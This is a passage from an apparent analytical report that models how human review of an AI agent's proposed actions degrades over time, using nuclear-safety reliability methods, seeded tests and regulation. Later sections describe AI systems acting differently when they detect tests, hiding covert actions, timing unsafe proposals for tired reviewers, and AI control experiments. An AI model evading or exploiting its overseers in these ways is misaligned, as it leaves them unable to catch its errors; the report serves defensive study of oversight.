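The example multiplies the monitor's miss probability by the reviewer's, which treats them as independent. A reviewer who knows that the monitor has already passed a proposal may rely on that. Suppose that in 20 percent of the monitor's misses the reviewer simply follows the monitor, and otherwise judges the proposal as usual. With c for the share of cases in which the reviewer follows, the probability that the reviewer misses an action the monitor has missed is

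c + (1 − c) × q

With q = 0.20, this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.36, and the number of uncaught actions rises from 0.04 to 0.072 a year.

THERP's rules for dependence have the same form. Its low, moderate and high levels correspond to c = 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2, so the assumed 20 percent lies between moderate and high. The table uses q = 0.20 throughout.

| Dependence | Reviewer's miss probability after the monitor has missed | Uncaught actions a year |
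|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| Low | 0.24 | 0.048 |
| Moderate | 0.31 | 0.063 |
| The assumed 20 percent | 0.36 | 0.072 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.120 |
| Complete | 1 | 0.200 |

Dependence also limits how much training can reduce the risk. If the reviewer follows the monitor in 20 percent of its misses, those cases alone produce 0.04 uncaught actions a year, however skilled the reviewer is. In the example, dependence raises the starting figure from 0.02 to 0.056 uncaught actions a year, and the figure at year 3 with ρ = 0.8 from 0.04 to 0.072. The reviewer's decline then increases the risk by less than a third over three years, whereas it doubled the risk when the barriers were independent. An organization in this position would reduce the risk more by hiding the monitor's verdict until the reviewer has decided than by improving refresher training.

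The only data on this come from Anthropic's permission experiment. The testers caught 5 percent of the commands that the classifier let through and 15 percent of the rest, and fitting the formula to these rates gives a c of about 0.65. This estimate rests on only six catches, so c could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to almost 0.9. The testers made their decisions separately from the classifier, so hiding its verdict would not have helped them. The arithmetic is the same for both kinds of dependence, so the analyst has to ask which one is present.

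The share c may also change over time. If the reviewer comes to trust the monitor, as people do with other reliable automation, c could rise from 0.2 to 0.4 by year 3, and uncaught actions would then number 0.104 a year. Part of the reviewer's decline would be growing dependence on the monitor, which would not show up in a test of the reviewer alone.

### When unsafe actions become more common

The agent has so far made two unsafe proposals a year. If that number doubles every year, it reaches 16 at year 3. With ρ = 0.8 and no dependence, the number of uncaught actions is then 16 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.32 a year, 16 times the starting figure. The reviewer's decline accounts for a factor of 2 and the growth in unsafe proposals for a factor of 8. If the reviewer never declined, 0.16 actions a year would still go uncaught.

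If unsafe proposals grow by more than 26 percent a year, they more than double over three years, which adds more risk than the reviewer's decline does in this case. The decline is also limited because q can't go above 1, so a reviewer who starts with q = 0.10 can become at most ten times worse, while the number of proposals has no such limit.

Unsafe proposals may not double each year. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests tripled in a little over a year, but not all of them were unsafe, and better agents may make fewer dangerous proposals. If the volume of work doubles each year while the unsafe share halves, the number of unsafe proposals stays at two. After three years, the reviewer has to find two unsafe proposals among eight times as many. People miss rare targets more often, so q would probably rise faster.

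Growth in unsafe proposals is also a reason to consider improving the monitor. With q at 0.20, the organization would have to cut the monitor's miss probability from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent to return the year 3 risk to its starting level of 0.02. No refresher could do the same, because it would have to lower q from 0.20 to about 0.01, far below the reviewer's starting value.

### Where fatigue and cost pressure enter

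The model should account for fatigue separately from effective age, because a night's rest removes most fatigue. An analyst can calculate f, the chance that fatigue causes a miss, averaged over the reviews in a working day. If fatigue and long-term decline cause misses independently, the combined miss probability is 1 − (1 − q)(1 − f).

Turan assumes that a reviewer makes no fatigue errors up to a capacity of 50 reviews and then deteriorates. Under this curve, f would average 0.02 for someone who reviews 60 proposals a day and 0.34 for someone who reviews 120.

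| Proposals a day | Unsafe proposals a year | f | Combined miss probability (q = 0.20) | Uncaught actions a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.043 |
| 120 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.188 |

Doubling the work more than quadruples the risk, because there are twice as many unsafe proposals and the reviewer is more than twice as likely to miss each one. The size of this effect depends on a curve that Turan assumed, but any reviewer with limited capacity will show something like it. The model should therefore make q depend on the number of proposals, or it will understate the effect of growth.

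Cost pressure can act at several points. It may lead an organization to skip some reviews, which removes the barrier for those actions. If a share s of the actions the monitor misses also go unreviewed, the probability that nobody stops a missed action is s + (1 − s) × q. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the share of changes without human review rose by at least 9 percentage points a year. Applying that rate to this approval step for three years gives s = 0.27 and a probability of 0.42, so the number of uncaught actions rises from 0.04 to 0.083 a year. Giving the reviewer no refreshers has about the same effect. This calculation assumes that the unreviewed actions are as dangerous as the others.

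Managers under cost pressure may also cancel training. If they cancel the refreshers at years 2 and 2.5, the last one before year 3 is at year 1.5. The effective age at year 3 is then 1.8 years, and q is 0.28 instead of 0.20. Managers may also cut the time allowed for each proposal, which could immediately raise the miss probability by more than years of gradual decline would. An analyst would model the shorter deadline as a step increase in q₀ on the day it takes effect.

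With dependence, skipped reviews and growth included, the model becomes

uncaught actions per year = N(t) × m × [s + (1 − s) × (c + (1 − c) × q(t))]

With all four values above (N = 16, s = 0.27, c = 0.20 and q = 0.20), the model gives 0.85 uncaught actions a year at year 3, more than 40 times the starting figure. This combination of assumptions is pessimistic and the result is not a forecast, but each term has some support in the evidence on reviewers or software companies.

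### Which assumptions matter most

The base case has ρ = 0.8, no dependence, no growth and no skipped reviews, and gives 0.04 uncaught actions a year. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | Changed value | Uncaught actions a year at year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in unsafe proposals | None | Doubling | 0.32 |
| Share of the monitor's misses in which the reviewer follows it | 0 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
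| Monitor's miss probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Reviewer's starting miss probability, q₀ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Share of actions nobody reviews | 0 | 0.27 | 0.083 |
| Share of decline that refreshers remove, ρ | 0.8 | 0 | 0.080 |
| Yearly increase in the miss probability, a | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.074 |

Growth ranks first by a wide margin because it compounds. The order depends on how far the analyst moves each assumption, so the table is only a rough guide, but the changed values for q₀, the unreviewed share and a do have a source. Participants in Yan's experiment who judged every action approved 40 percent of the overreaching ones, and the increase of 0.27 is the pessimistic figure for someone who stops practicing a skill for a year.

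The rate of decline has the least effect on the result, even though the model is built around it. Its effect would be greater over ten years or with poorer refreshers, but in the short run the starting value q₀ matters more. If reviewers already miss 86 percent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, they have little room to get worse. An organization should therefore find out how good its reviewers are now before it estimates how fast they are declining.

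The absolute figures are also very uncertain. If N, m and q could each be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the errors are independent, their product could be wrong by a factor of nearly 7. The 0.04 could then be anything from 0.006 to 0.27. The increase from 0.02 to 0.04 that the model attributes to decline is much smaller than this range. Murray and colleagues' method of combining ranges would show this uncertainty but not reduce it.

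The ratio of the risks at two dates is easier to estimate than either risk alone. If the number of unsafe proposals (N) and the monitor's miss probability (m) stay the same, the risk at year 3 divided by the risk at the start is just q(3)/q₀. In the example this ratio is 2 whether two unsafe proposals arrive each year or two hundred. An organization could therefore estimate how much of its reviewers' protection it had lost by testing only the reviewers, on two dates and with the same kind of unsafe proposals. To compare the risk with a fixed limit, such as one uncaught action in 100 years, it would still need N and m.

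## How could an organization measure its oversight and restore it?

Nuclear plants test their safety equipment and control-room operators on a schedule, and regulations specify what a plant must do after a bad result. An organization that relies on people to approve an AI system's actions could borrow from both kinds of testing if it can find a fair way to test its reviewers.

### The Maintenance Rule

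*NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule*, a history from the Union of Concerned Scientists, recounts how the NRC warned plant owners about ineffective maintenance before it wrote a regulation. The NRC issued the regulation, 10 CFR 50.65, in July 1991, and it took effect five years later. Known as the Maintenance Rule, it requires plants to monitor whether their maintenance works, but it does not prescribe new maintenance methods or set how often to overhaul a pump.

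Each plant lists the systems the rule covers, which include some ordinary equipment whose failure could disable a safety system or shut down the reactor. The plant sets performance criteria for each system, such as limits on preventable failures in two years and on hours out of service. A system that meets its criteria stays on the normal maintenance schedule. If a system misses them, the plant usually monitors it more closely, and engineers find the cause, fix it, and track the system against specific goals until it recovers. At least every two years, the plant also reviews the whole program, including whether it takes equipment out of service for maintenance so often that the lost time outweighs the gain in reliability.

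The rule doesn't require a value for the aging acceleration or the age improvement factor, because the plant acts on test results rather than forecasts. This helps anyone who oversees AI, since nobody has measured either number for a reviewer. But good equipment fails too rarely for such criteria to catch slow wear. Suppose a component's probability of failing on demand doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, and the plant tests it monthly with a limit of two failures in two years. The chance that it exceeds the limit is only about 1 percent. Reviewers miss things far more often than pumps fail to start, so an organization needs fewer tests to detect a change in their performance.

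The NRC is rewriting many of its regulations under an executive order of May 2025, and in July 2026 it proposed a package of 17 measures. Neither the announcement (NRC, 2026) nor Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* lists the Maintenance Rule among the changes. The package would allow license renewals of up to 40 years instead of 20, partly because the NRC believes that plants detect and resolve aging problems in time. Longer renewals would therefore make monitoring more important.

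A further proposal in September would apply to existing plants as well as new ones and aims to remove outdated requirements, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The Health Physics Society's list of planned rules (HPS, 2026) shows that the proposal affects both Part 50 of the regulations, which contains the Maintenance Rule, and Part 55, which covers operator licensing, so either program could change. The public can comment until November 9, 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC's Routine Nuclear Plant License Tweaks*, and plants must follow the existing rules until the NRC issues a final one.

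### Requalifying the operators

Reactor operators in the United States requalify in cycles of no more than 24 months. They must pass a written examination each cycle and, every year, an operating test that includes simulated accidents. The NRC can require an operator who fails to complete more training before returning to licensed duties. Operators must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, currently seven of 8 hours or five of 12. Those who work fewer must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before they can resume licensed duties.

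In aging terms, this is maintenance of a human component. The examination reveals lost skill, the training restores some of it, and the minimum number of shifts slows the loss. The simulator also lets operators practice handling accidents they may never see at work. Reviewers of an AI system that rarely does anything dangerous would need such practice too. This maintenance doesn't guarantee good performance, since many licensed crews in the Halden study still struggled with the hard accidents.

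An organization could hold a similar session for its AI reviewers, using prepared proposals, some of them unsafe. This would show what reviewers can do when they know it is a test, but not what they do late in the day, after fifty harmless approvals, with other work waiting.

### Seeded tests

A seeded test is a known unsafe case that an organization places in a reviewer's normal work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection. While a screener examines X-rays of real bags, software occasionally adds the image of a gun, a knife or a bomb. The software tells screeners when a threat they reported was fictional and points out any they missed. The airport gets a detection rate for each screener. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests this method as a model for people who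 oversee automated decisions.

Projected threats are a proven way to measure performance. In 2016, Renata Meuter and Philippe Lacherez analyzed four months of projected-threat data from baggage screeners and found that screeners caught fewer of the threats on longer shifts with many bags per minute, which a count of screened bags would not have shown.

The evidence that projected threats also make screeners better is weaker. EDPS credits them with keeping screeners attentive but gives no figure for the improvement. The best support comes from a 2007 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, which found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep catching targets later, when targets were rare and feedback had stopped.

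A test of one step also gives little information about the others. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although American airports had used threat image projection for years. Those attempts tested the whole checkpoint, including the search of passengers, so they do not measure how well screeners read X-rays. An organization overseeing AI would likewise have to test the monitor, the reviewer and the stop control together at least occasionally.

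Anthropic's permission experiment was a seeded test of AI oversight, although each tester saw only one dangerous command. An organization could repeat the exercise with its own staff if it followed a few conditions:

- The seeded action must not run, even if the reviewer approves it.
- Seeds should resemble what the agent might really propose, including subtle errors.
- Each round needs the same mix of difficulty, or a rise in the miss probability may only mean that the seeds got harder.
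- The organization should also count the safe proposals that reviewers reject, because someone who rejects everything catches every seed. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that measures against automation bias can lead people to discount an AI's output too much.

Seeding also makes reviewers see unsafe proposals more often. A reviewer who judges 60 proposals a day sees about 15,000 a year, of which perhaps two are really unsafe. With 70 seeds a quarter, nearly 2 percent of the proposals would be unsafe, and seeds would outnumber real dangers by 140 to 1. If the reviewer can't tell the two apart, the seeds probably help the reviewer catch real dangers, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. If the reviewer learns to recognize the seeds, the results measure only how well the reviewer catches seeds, and the organization may greatly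 overestimate its oversight.

### How many seeds it takes

Suppose an organization accepts a miss probability q of 0.10 and wants to know if it has risen to 0.20. It will tolerate a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. The standard approximation for the number of seeds is

n = [(1.645 × √(q₀(1 − q₀)) + 0.842 × √(q₁(1 − q₁))) ÷ (q₁ − q₀)]²

where q₀ is 0.10 and q₁ is 0.20. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 and 80 percent. The result is 69, or about 70 seeds. In practice, the organization would act if reviewers missed 12 or more of the 70. An exact calculation gives a false alarm 4 percent of the time and detects the rise 77 percent of the time. If the organization repeats the test next quarter and the miss probability is still 0.20, the chance of detecting it at least once is about 95 percent.

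Smaller changes take many more seeds to detect. Detecting a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 takes about 250 seeds, while detecting a rise from 0.10 to 0.40 takes only 13. These figures are for comparing reviewers with a fixed standard. Measuring the ratio of risks at two dates means comparing two rounds of tests to see if the same reviewers have got worse. That takes about 160 seeds in each round because chance affects both results.

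A single reviewer who judges 60 proposals a day, 1 percent of them seeded, would need more than five months to see 70 seeds. A team of ten would see that many in 12 working days, but the team's miss rate may not show which reviewer is responsible. If nine reviewers miss 10 percent of seeds and the tenth approves everything, the team misses 19 percent, almost the same as if every reviewer had drifted to missing 20 percent. The remedies differ, because in the first case only the tenth reviewer needs attention, and needs it immediately.

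### Catching a lapse early

A few seeds are enough to detect a reviewer who has stopped reading. A reviewer with a miss probability of 0.10 misses three seeds in a row once in a thousand times, while one who approves everything misses all three every time. The important factor here is how soon the test comes, so the exposure time from the nuclear formulas applies.

Suppose that review lapses into automatic approval at an invented rate of 0.5 a year, or once every two years on average, and that each test reveals any lapse, which a manager corrects the same day.

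| Time between tests | Average share of time lapsed | Chance of a lapse just before the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 4% |
| 3 months | 6% | 12% |
| 1 year | 21% | 39% |
| 2 years | 37% | 63% |

With quarterly tests, the review is lapsed about 6 percent of the time, or about 9 percent if managers take a month to act on a failed test. After two years without a test, the chance that it has lapsed is 63 percent. If a lapsed reviewer misses every unsafe proposal and one who has not lapsed misses 10 percent, the chance of missing an unsafe proposal at that point is 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.10 = 0.67.

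A team of ten could watch for both problems with one program that gives each reviewer three seeds per month. This would expose a lapsed reviewer within about a month, and the resulting 90 seeds per quarter are enough to distinguish a team miss probability of 0.20 from one of 0.10. If the lapse is a changed setting, such as automatic approval, the organization can check the setting daily without seeds.

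### Why a test at launch is not enough

Many organizations check an AI tool and its reviewers before they start using it. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), a conference paper on AI tools that help experts review nuclear risk assessments, argues that the quality of oversight at deployment may not predict its quality after two years. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank, bases this on learned carelessness, which is close to the complacency that psychologists have found in people who monitor reliable automation. A tool that is right 95 percent of the time may do the most damage once its users have stopped checking it. The two-year figure is illustrative rather than measured. Direct evidence on nuclear review is limited because few regulators use such tools yet.

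Most studies of automation bias examine fast decisions, but a nuclear technical review can take months, several people usually look at the same question, and reviewers have to justify their conclusions in writing. Stein thinks that these features help but that slow work brings its own problems. Reviewers may take the absence of a warning from the tool as proof that nothing is wrong, lose practice at manual review, or assume that a colleague has checked the output. A written justification that repeats the AI's reasoning would look like a review without checking the AI's work. He concludes that the central question is "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?"

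Stein recommends five controls. The last column of the table lists the part of the approval-step model that each control would most likely change.

| Control | What the organization does | Likely effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | A qualified person forms a first view before seeing the AI's output | The reviewer follows the AI less often (lower c) |
| Uncertainty and limits | The tool shows its assumptions, known limits and how sensitive its conclusion is to its inputs | Lower starting miss probability |
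| Traceability | Each AI finding links to the requirement and source document behind it | Lower starting miss probability |
| Manual review exercises | Staff do selected reviews without AI on a fixed schedule | Slower decline, or a better refresher |
| Accountability and monitoring | A named person answers for each judgment, and managers track how reviewers behave | Shorter exposure time for any decline |

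He would reserve independent verification for findings where an undetected error could be serious enough to justify the cost. His monitoring includes blind tests with deliberately inserted errors, or seeded tests. He suggests that a falling detection rate in these tests could give an early warning that the AI's accuracy figures would not. The paper doesn't specify how often to run the exercises, how many blind tests to use or what result should trigger action. The Maintenance Rule's performance criteria and the sample sizes above are one way to set these.

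### Signs between tests

Review logs can give hints between rounds of seeded tests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list several signs that a reviewer's attention may be failing:

- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
- Reviews of complicated proposals take no longer than reviews of simple ones.
- The reviewer disagrees with the agent less often over time, or less often as the work gets more complex.
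- The reviewer does not ask for more information when the stakes rise.

They also suggest checking whether the agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire. An agent trained on people's approvals could learn to produce whatever a tired reviewer accepts, and the organization would then be training it to weaken oversight.

All these signs have innocent explanations. Suppose 2 percent of an agent's proposals are unsafe and the reviewer catches 90 percent of them, and so rejects 1.8 percent of all proposals. If a better agent makes half as many unsafe proposals, the rejection rate falls to 0.9 percent. It also falls to 0.9 percent if the agent stays the same and the reviewer begins to miss 55 percent of the unsafe proposals. The organization can use seeds to distinguish the two cases because it knows how many it planted. The same problem affects EDPS's example of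 Viogén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of the recommendations deserved a challenge.

The study of silent code defects gives some support for using review time as an indicator, since people spent longer on the defects they caught. Review time would become much less useful if managers rewarded it, because a reviewer can leave a proposal open for five minutes without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could later use the data to judge employees. An organization could reduce both problems if it used logs only to decide when to run a seeded test and followed a missed seed with a break, a change of task or retraining, the responses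 Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

### Which controls researchers have tested

Stein's paper and the one by Mitchell and colleagues propose controls but don't test them. There is evidence for some of the controls from other kinds of work.

Experimental evidence supports asking people for their own judgment before showing them an AI's advice. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 199 people made decisions about nutrition with an AI's help. Designs that made them think before accepting its advice, for example by deciding first, reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so an organization that chose tools by user satisfaction would probably reject them.

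Personal accountability also helped in a flight simulator experiment that Stein cites, where it reduced errors of both omission and commission. Teams, however, were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. This is a reason for caution about the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person confirms a decision. EDPS recommends the principle and describes a version in which both people judge separately, without seeing each other's answer, which should make their judgments less dependent on each other.

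AI explanations have done little to protect reviewers from bad advice. In a study of American clinicians that Stein describes, accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also explained its advice, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement. So a link to the source document helps only if the reviewer opens it.

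Training works better when people experience the automation failing than when they only hear warnings that it might. Stein and EDPS both report this, and Stein adds that such training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Seeded tests with feedback give people some of the same experience during ordinary work.

Nobody has shown that regular work without AI, the obvious remedy for skill loss, makes people better at catching an AI's errors. Nor has anyone tested most of the warning signs as predictors of missed errors, and two of them, the requests for more information and the changes in the agent's style, are new ideas from Mitchell and colleagues. Older studies of watchkeeping support breaks and rotation, but researchers have yet to measure how much these measures help someone who approves an agent's actions.

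### Measuring what a refresher restores

An organization could estimate the age improvement factor ρ for its own training by testing reviewers at the start, just before a refresher and just after it:

ρ = (q before − q after) ÷ (q before − q at the start)

If the miss probability was 0.10 at the start, 0.20 before the refresher and 0.12 after it, ρ is 0.08 ÷ 0.10 = 0.8. But with 70 seeds in each test, the difference between 0.20 and 0.12 has a margin of error of about ±0.12, so the refresher might have done nothing. Reliably showing any effect would take about 260 seeds before the refresher and 260 after it. A team of ten that sees 90 seeds a quarter would need almost three quarters to collect each set.

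The organization could train half the team in one quarter and the other half in the next. The untrained half would show how much of any improvement came from practice, easier seeds or a quieter month. A test just after training may overstate the refresher's benefit, because people are alert when they have just heard about missed dangers. A second test three months later would show how much of the benefit lasts. Vrbanic and colleagues had to assign ρ by judgment for their reactor. An organization can measure it for a reviewer, but only with several hundred seeds.

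### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use, and to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

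These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Many approval steps will never come under Article 14 because it covers only high-risk systems, which the European Commission estimated would make up 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market. The rules would probably cover the lender in the earlier example but not a company whose coding agent asks before deleting files.

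Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to measure how well overseers perform, either initially or later. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" implies some assessment, because requiring effective oversight means little if nobody checks whether it works. They say that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require such a costly step for every high-risk system. They propose instead that the Act's technical standards refer to the current state of research, which would let the requirement become stricter as evidence accumulates.

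Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the provider must make overseers aware of automation bias, but the deployer controls the workload, training and time that affect how often it occurs. Enforcement would also be difficult, because one bad approval cannot prove automation bias and a regulator would need to find a pattern across many decisions. They suggest that experts could examine the time stamps of decisions for signs of poor attention. The Act requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. A deployer that kept only the minimum could not show, two years after launch, how long its reviewers used to spend on each decision.

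## Where does human oversight of AI differ from a worn component?

A pump in its twentieth year usually moves the same amount of water against the same pressure as in its first, so if it fails more often, the pump has changed. That inference often fails for people who review AI, because the AI system, the number of proposals to review and the organization's rules can all change faster than the reviewer does.

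### When the load grows

A reviewer who has lost no skill can still fail if a new model produces more work, or work that is harder to check. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a capability–control gap. This is the difference between what AI systems can do and what people, institutions and safeguards can do to evaluate, monitor and interrupt them. They use the term as shorthand because neither capability nor control has an agreed measure. They caution that a widening gap doesn't prove control is inadequate, since safeguards may have margin to spare, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

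For a single approval step, load and capacity can both be measured in hours of work, so a load–capacity model, like the one for the thinning pipe at Surry, fits better than an aging rate. Suppose a team has 30 hours for review each week and receives 100 proposals that need 15 minutes each, or 25 hours of work. Every quarter the number of proposals grows by 10 percent and the time each one needs grows by 5 percent. Reviewers miss 10 percent of the unsafe proposals they read properly, and they approve any proposals they don't have time to read.

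| Time since the start | Hours needed per week | Share of proposals read properly | Share of unsafe proposals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 100% | 10% |
| 3 months | 29 | 100% | 10% |
| 6 months | 33 | 90% | 19% |
| 1 year | 44 | 67% | 39% |
| 2 years | 79 | 38% | 66% |

Nothing changes for almost four months. After two years the team misses two-thirds of the unsafe proposals, although every reviewer is as skilled as on the first day. The team needs more hours, fewer proposals, or a monitor that screens out the safe ones. An analyst who fitted an aging rate to these numbers would probably recommend refresher training instead, which would not help. The company could have predicted the shortfall from its workload records, without testing anyone.

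Extra hours don't help if the errors become too subtle for the reviewer. In the bell-curve model used earlier for skill loss, harder errors and weaker reviewers have the same effect, because raising the threshold a judgment must clear is equivalent to lowering the curve. If errors become harder by 0.75 standard deviations, the miss probability rises from 0.10 to 0.30. At the decay rate from the studies of unused skills, a reviewer would have to go more than nine months without practice to decline that much.

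Seeded tests can distinguish a decline in reviewers from a growth in load if the organization keeps two sets of planted errors, one that stays the same from year to year and one that imitates the current AI system's errors. If reviewers miss 10 percent of the fixed set and 30 percent of the updated set, the load has grown. If they miss 30 percent of both, the reviewers have probably declined. The fixed set has to be large enough that reviewers don't memorize it.

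A new AI model can also change several parts of the risk calculation at once. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 22 experts that focused on catastrophic misuse of AI and some forms of loss of control. They note that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, which they think is rarely justified.

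The approval-step model has five parameters (N, m, s, c and q), which makes ten pairs that could be correlated. The earlier uncertainty range, a factor of nearly 7, was calculated as if the errors in N, m and q were independent and so partly cancelled. If all three are wrong by a factor of 3 in the same direction, the factor is 27. Estimating ten correlations would take data that nobody has, and Jackson and colleagues regard this need for data as a strong reason to keep the number of parameters small.

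### When the AI system can detect a test

An AI system may behave differently when there are signs that someone is testing it, whereas corrosion continues at the same rate whether or not an inspector is due. In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When they did, they took fewer covert actions, such as hiding what they had done, and further experiments suggested that recognizing the test was part of the cause. Participants in the workshop raised the same concern about benchmarks, which supply many of the inputs to AI risk models.

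Wisakanto and colleagues conclude that an AI system, unlike a pump, can find and exploit failure modes that nobody has listed, so its probability of failure changes over time in ways that component data can't predict. They compare modeling this to modeling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

An AI system's ability to detect tests doesn't change the miss probability measured with seeded tests, because people write the seeds and the score describes the reviewer. It may change which unsafe actions reach the reviewer, and when. In the study of silent code defects, participants missed 25 percent of the defects in one task and 92 percent in another. A test with equal numbers of both kinds would give a miss probability of about 0.59. If the AI system's real errors are all of the second kind, the true miss probability is 0.92.

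Timing works the same way. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 percent of unsafe proposals during the first two-thirds of the day and 40 percent during the last third. Test proposals seeded evenly over the day would give a miss rate of 20 percent, but the rate would be 40 percent for an agent that proposes unsafe actions only late in the day. The agent would not have to plan this, because training on approvals could teach it which proposals get through and when. The 2025 finding shows only that behavior in tests can differ from behavior elsewhere, not that any deployed system does this.

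The seeded test result is a fair estimate of the reviewer's miss rate if unsafe actions are ordinary mistakes unrelated to the reviewer's attention. If the AI system exploits the reviewer's weak points, the result is only a lower limit on that rate. An organization can't tell which case applies from the test score.

Nuclear regulators have a comparable problem with saboteurs. A PRA normally leaves out sabotage because past records don't show how often attacks will happen and attackers look for the weakest point. The NRC instead assumes an attack happens, specifies what the attackers can do, and uses trained teams to stage mock attacks at each plant at least every three years. These exercises test whether the defenses hold against a competent attacker, but they can't be used to estimate how often attacks will happen.

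Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research took a similar approach to AI in 2023. They had a capable model write code with deliberately hidden flaws and measured how well a weaker, trusted model and a limited amount of human auditing stopped the flaws. But they counted every flaw that reached a human auditor as caught, which sets the miss probability q to zero. An organization could estimate q by giving a few colleagues the reviewers' schedules and past mistakes and asking them to write the hardest seeds they can. Those seeds would give a more cautious value of q than ordinary seeds.

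Even that would leave N uncertain. If an AI system holds back when detection looks likely, a weaker reviewer also receives more unsafe proposals. Suppose q rises from 0.10 to 0.40 and this causes unsafe proposals to rise from 2 to 10 a year. The reviewer then misses 4 a year instead of 0.2, a twentyfold increase, whereas the increase would be fourfold if N were fixed. Comparing seeded tests from two dates would understate how much protection the organization had lost, because the comparison assumes N is constant.

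### When managers remove the check

An aging model assumes that a component steadily gets worse until maintenance interrupts the decline. But people also get better at their jobs, as participants in the code-defect study did after seeing their first results, and a clearer approval screen could immediately lower every reviewer's miss probability. The equation for q can represent these improvements if the analyst allows a negative value of a, or a refresher that removes more than the accumulated decline, but the yearly rate then means little.

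Companies can also remove human oversight quickly. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage to those that give AI systems more control, and perhaps to become uncompetitive. If so, some managers will drop the check altogether. When Anthropic made an automated classifier the default in Claude Code, a single update replaced the human approval step for many users.

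In the worked example, 0.04 unsafe actions a year go uncaught with the reviewer in place at year 3. Without the reviewer, everything that the monitor misses goes ahead, which is 0.20 a year. Suppose managers remove reviewers at a rate of 0.2 a year (an invented figure). The probability that the reviewer is still in place after three years is then 0.55, and the expected rate of uncaught unsafe actions is 0.55 × 0.04 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.11 a year. That is nearly three times the rate for a reviewer who declines but is never removed.

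Removing a person does not always raise the risk. If the organization cuts the monitor's misses from 10 percent to 2 percent at the same time, the rate without a reviewer is again 0.04. In Anthropic's permission experiment, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than the paid testers did, so replacing the testers with the classifier would have been an improvement. A model that represents human oversight as a barrier has to allow for human oversight that works poorly.

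An American nuclear plant that wants to permanently change its licensed safety arrangements can calculate the effect on core damage frequency, and the NRC doesn't normally consider a change that would add more than 10 core damage events per million reactor-years. Even if the increase is small, the plant must also keep several independent layers of protection and monitor the results afterwards. An organization that wants to drop an approval step could likewise draw the event tree with and without the reviewer, compare the two, and keep measuring the monitor's performance once it works alone.

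The analyst still has to learn about the change in time. Workshop participants generally agreed that risk models should be updated in response to new evidence, not only on a schedule. Their examples of triggers include the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, and the failure of a core assumption. Jackson and colleagues add that a fixed schedule is too slow when things change rapidly and wastes effort when they don't. For an approval step, a change to the default permission settings should count as a trigger.

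I would not put much weight on the 0.2 in the calculation, or on any yearly rate for a decision of this kind.

Pumps fail more or less at random, whereas managers' decisions depend on costs, competitors and recent incidents. Presenting the two trees side by side is more honest than averaging them.

### When cost pressure feeds on its own results

An event tree runs in one direction, from the initiating event to the end state, so it can't represent the feedback loop that cost pressure creates. After a quiet year, managers decide they can review less, less review leads to an incident, and managers then restore the reviews. Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others, also can't represent recursive feedback without extensions, according to Jackson and colleagues.

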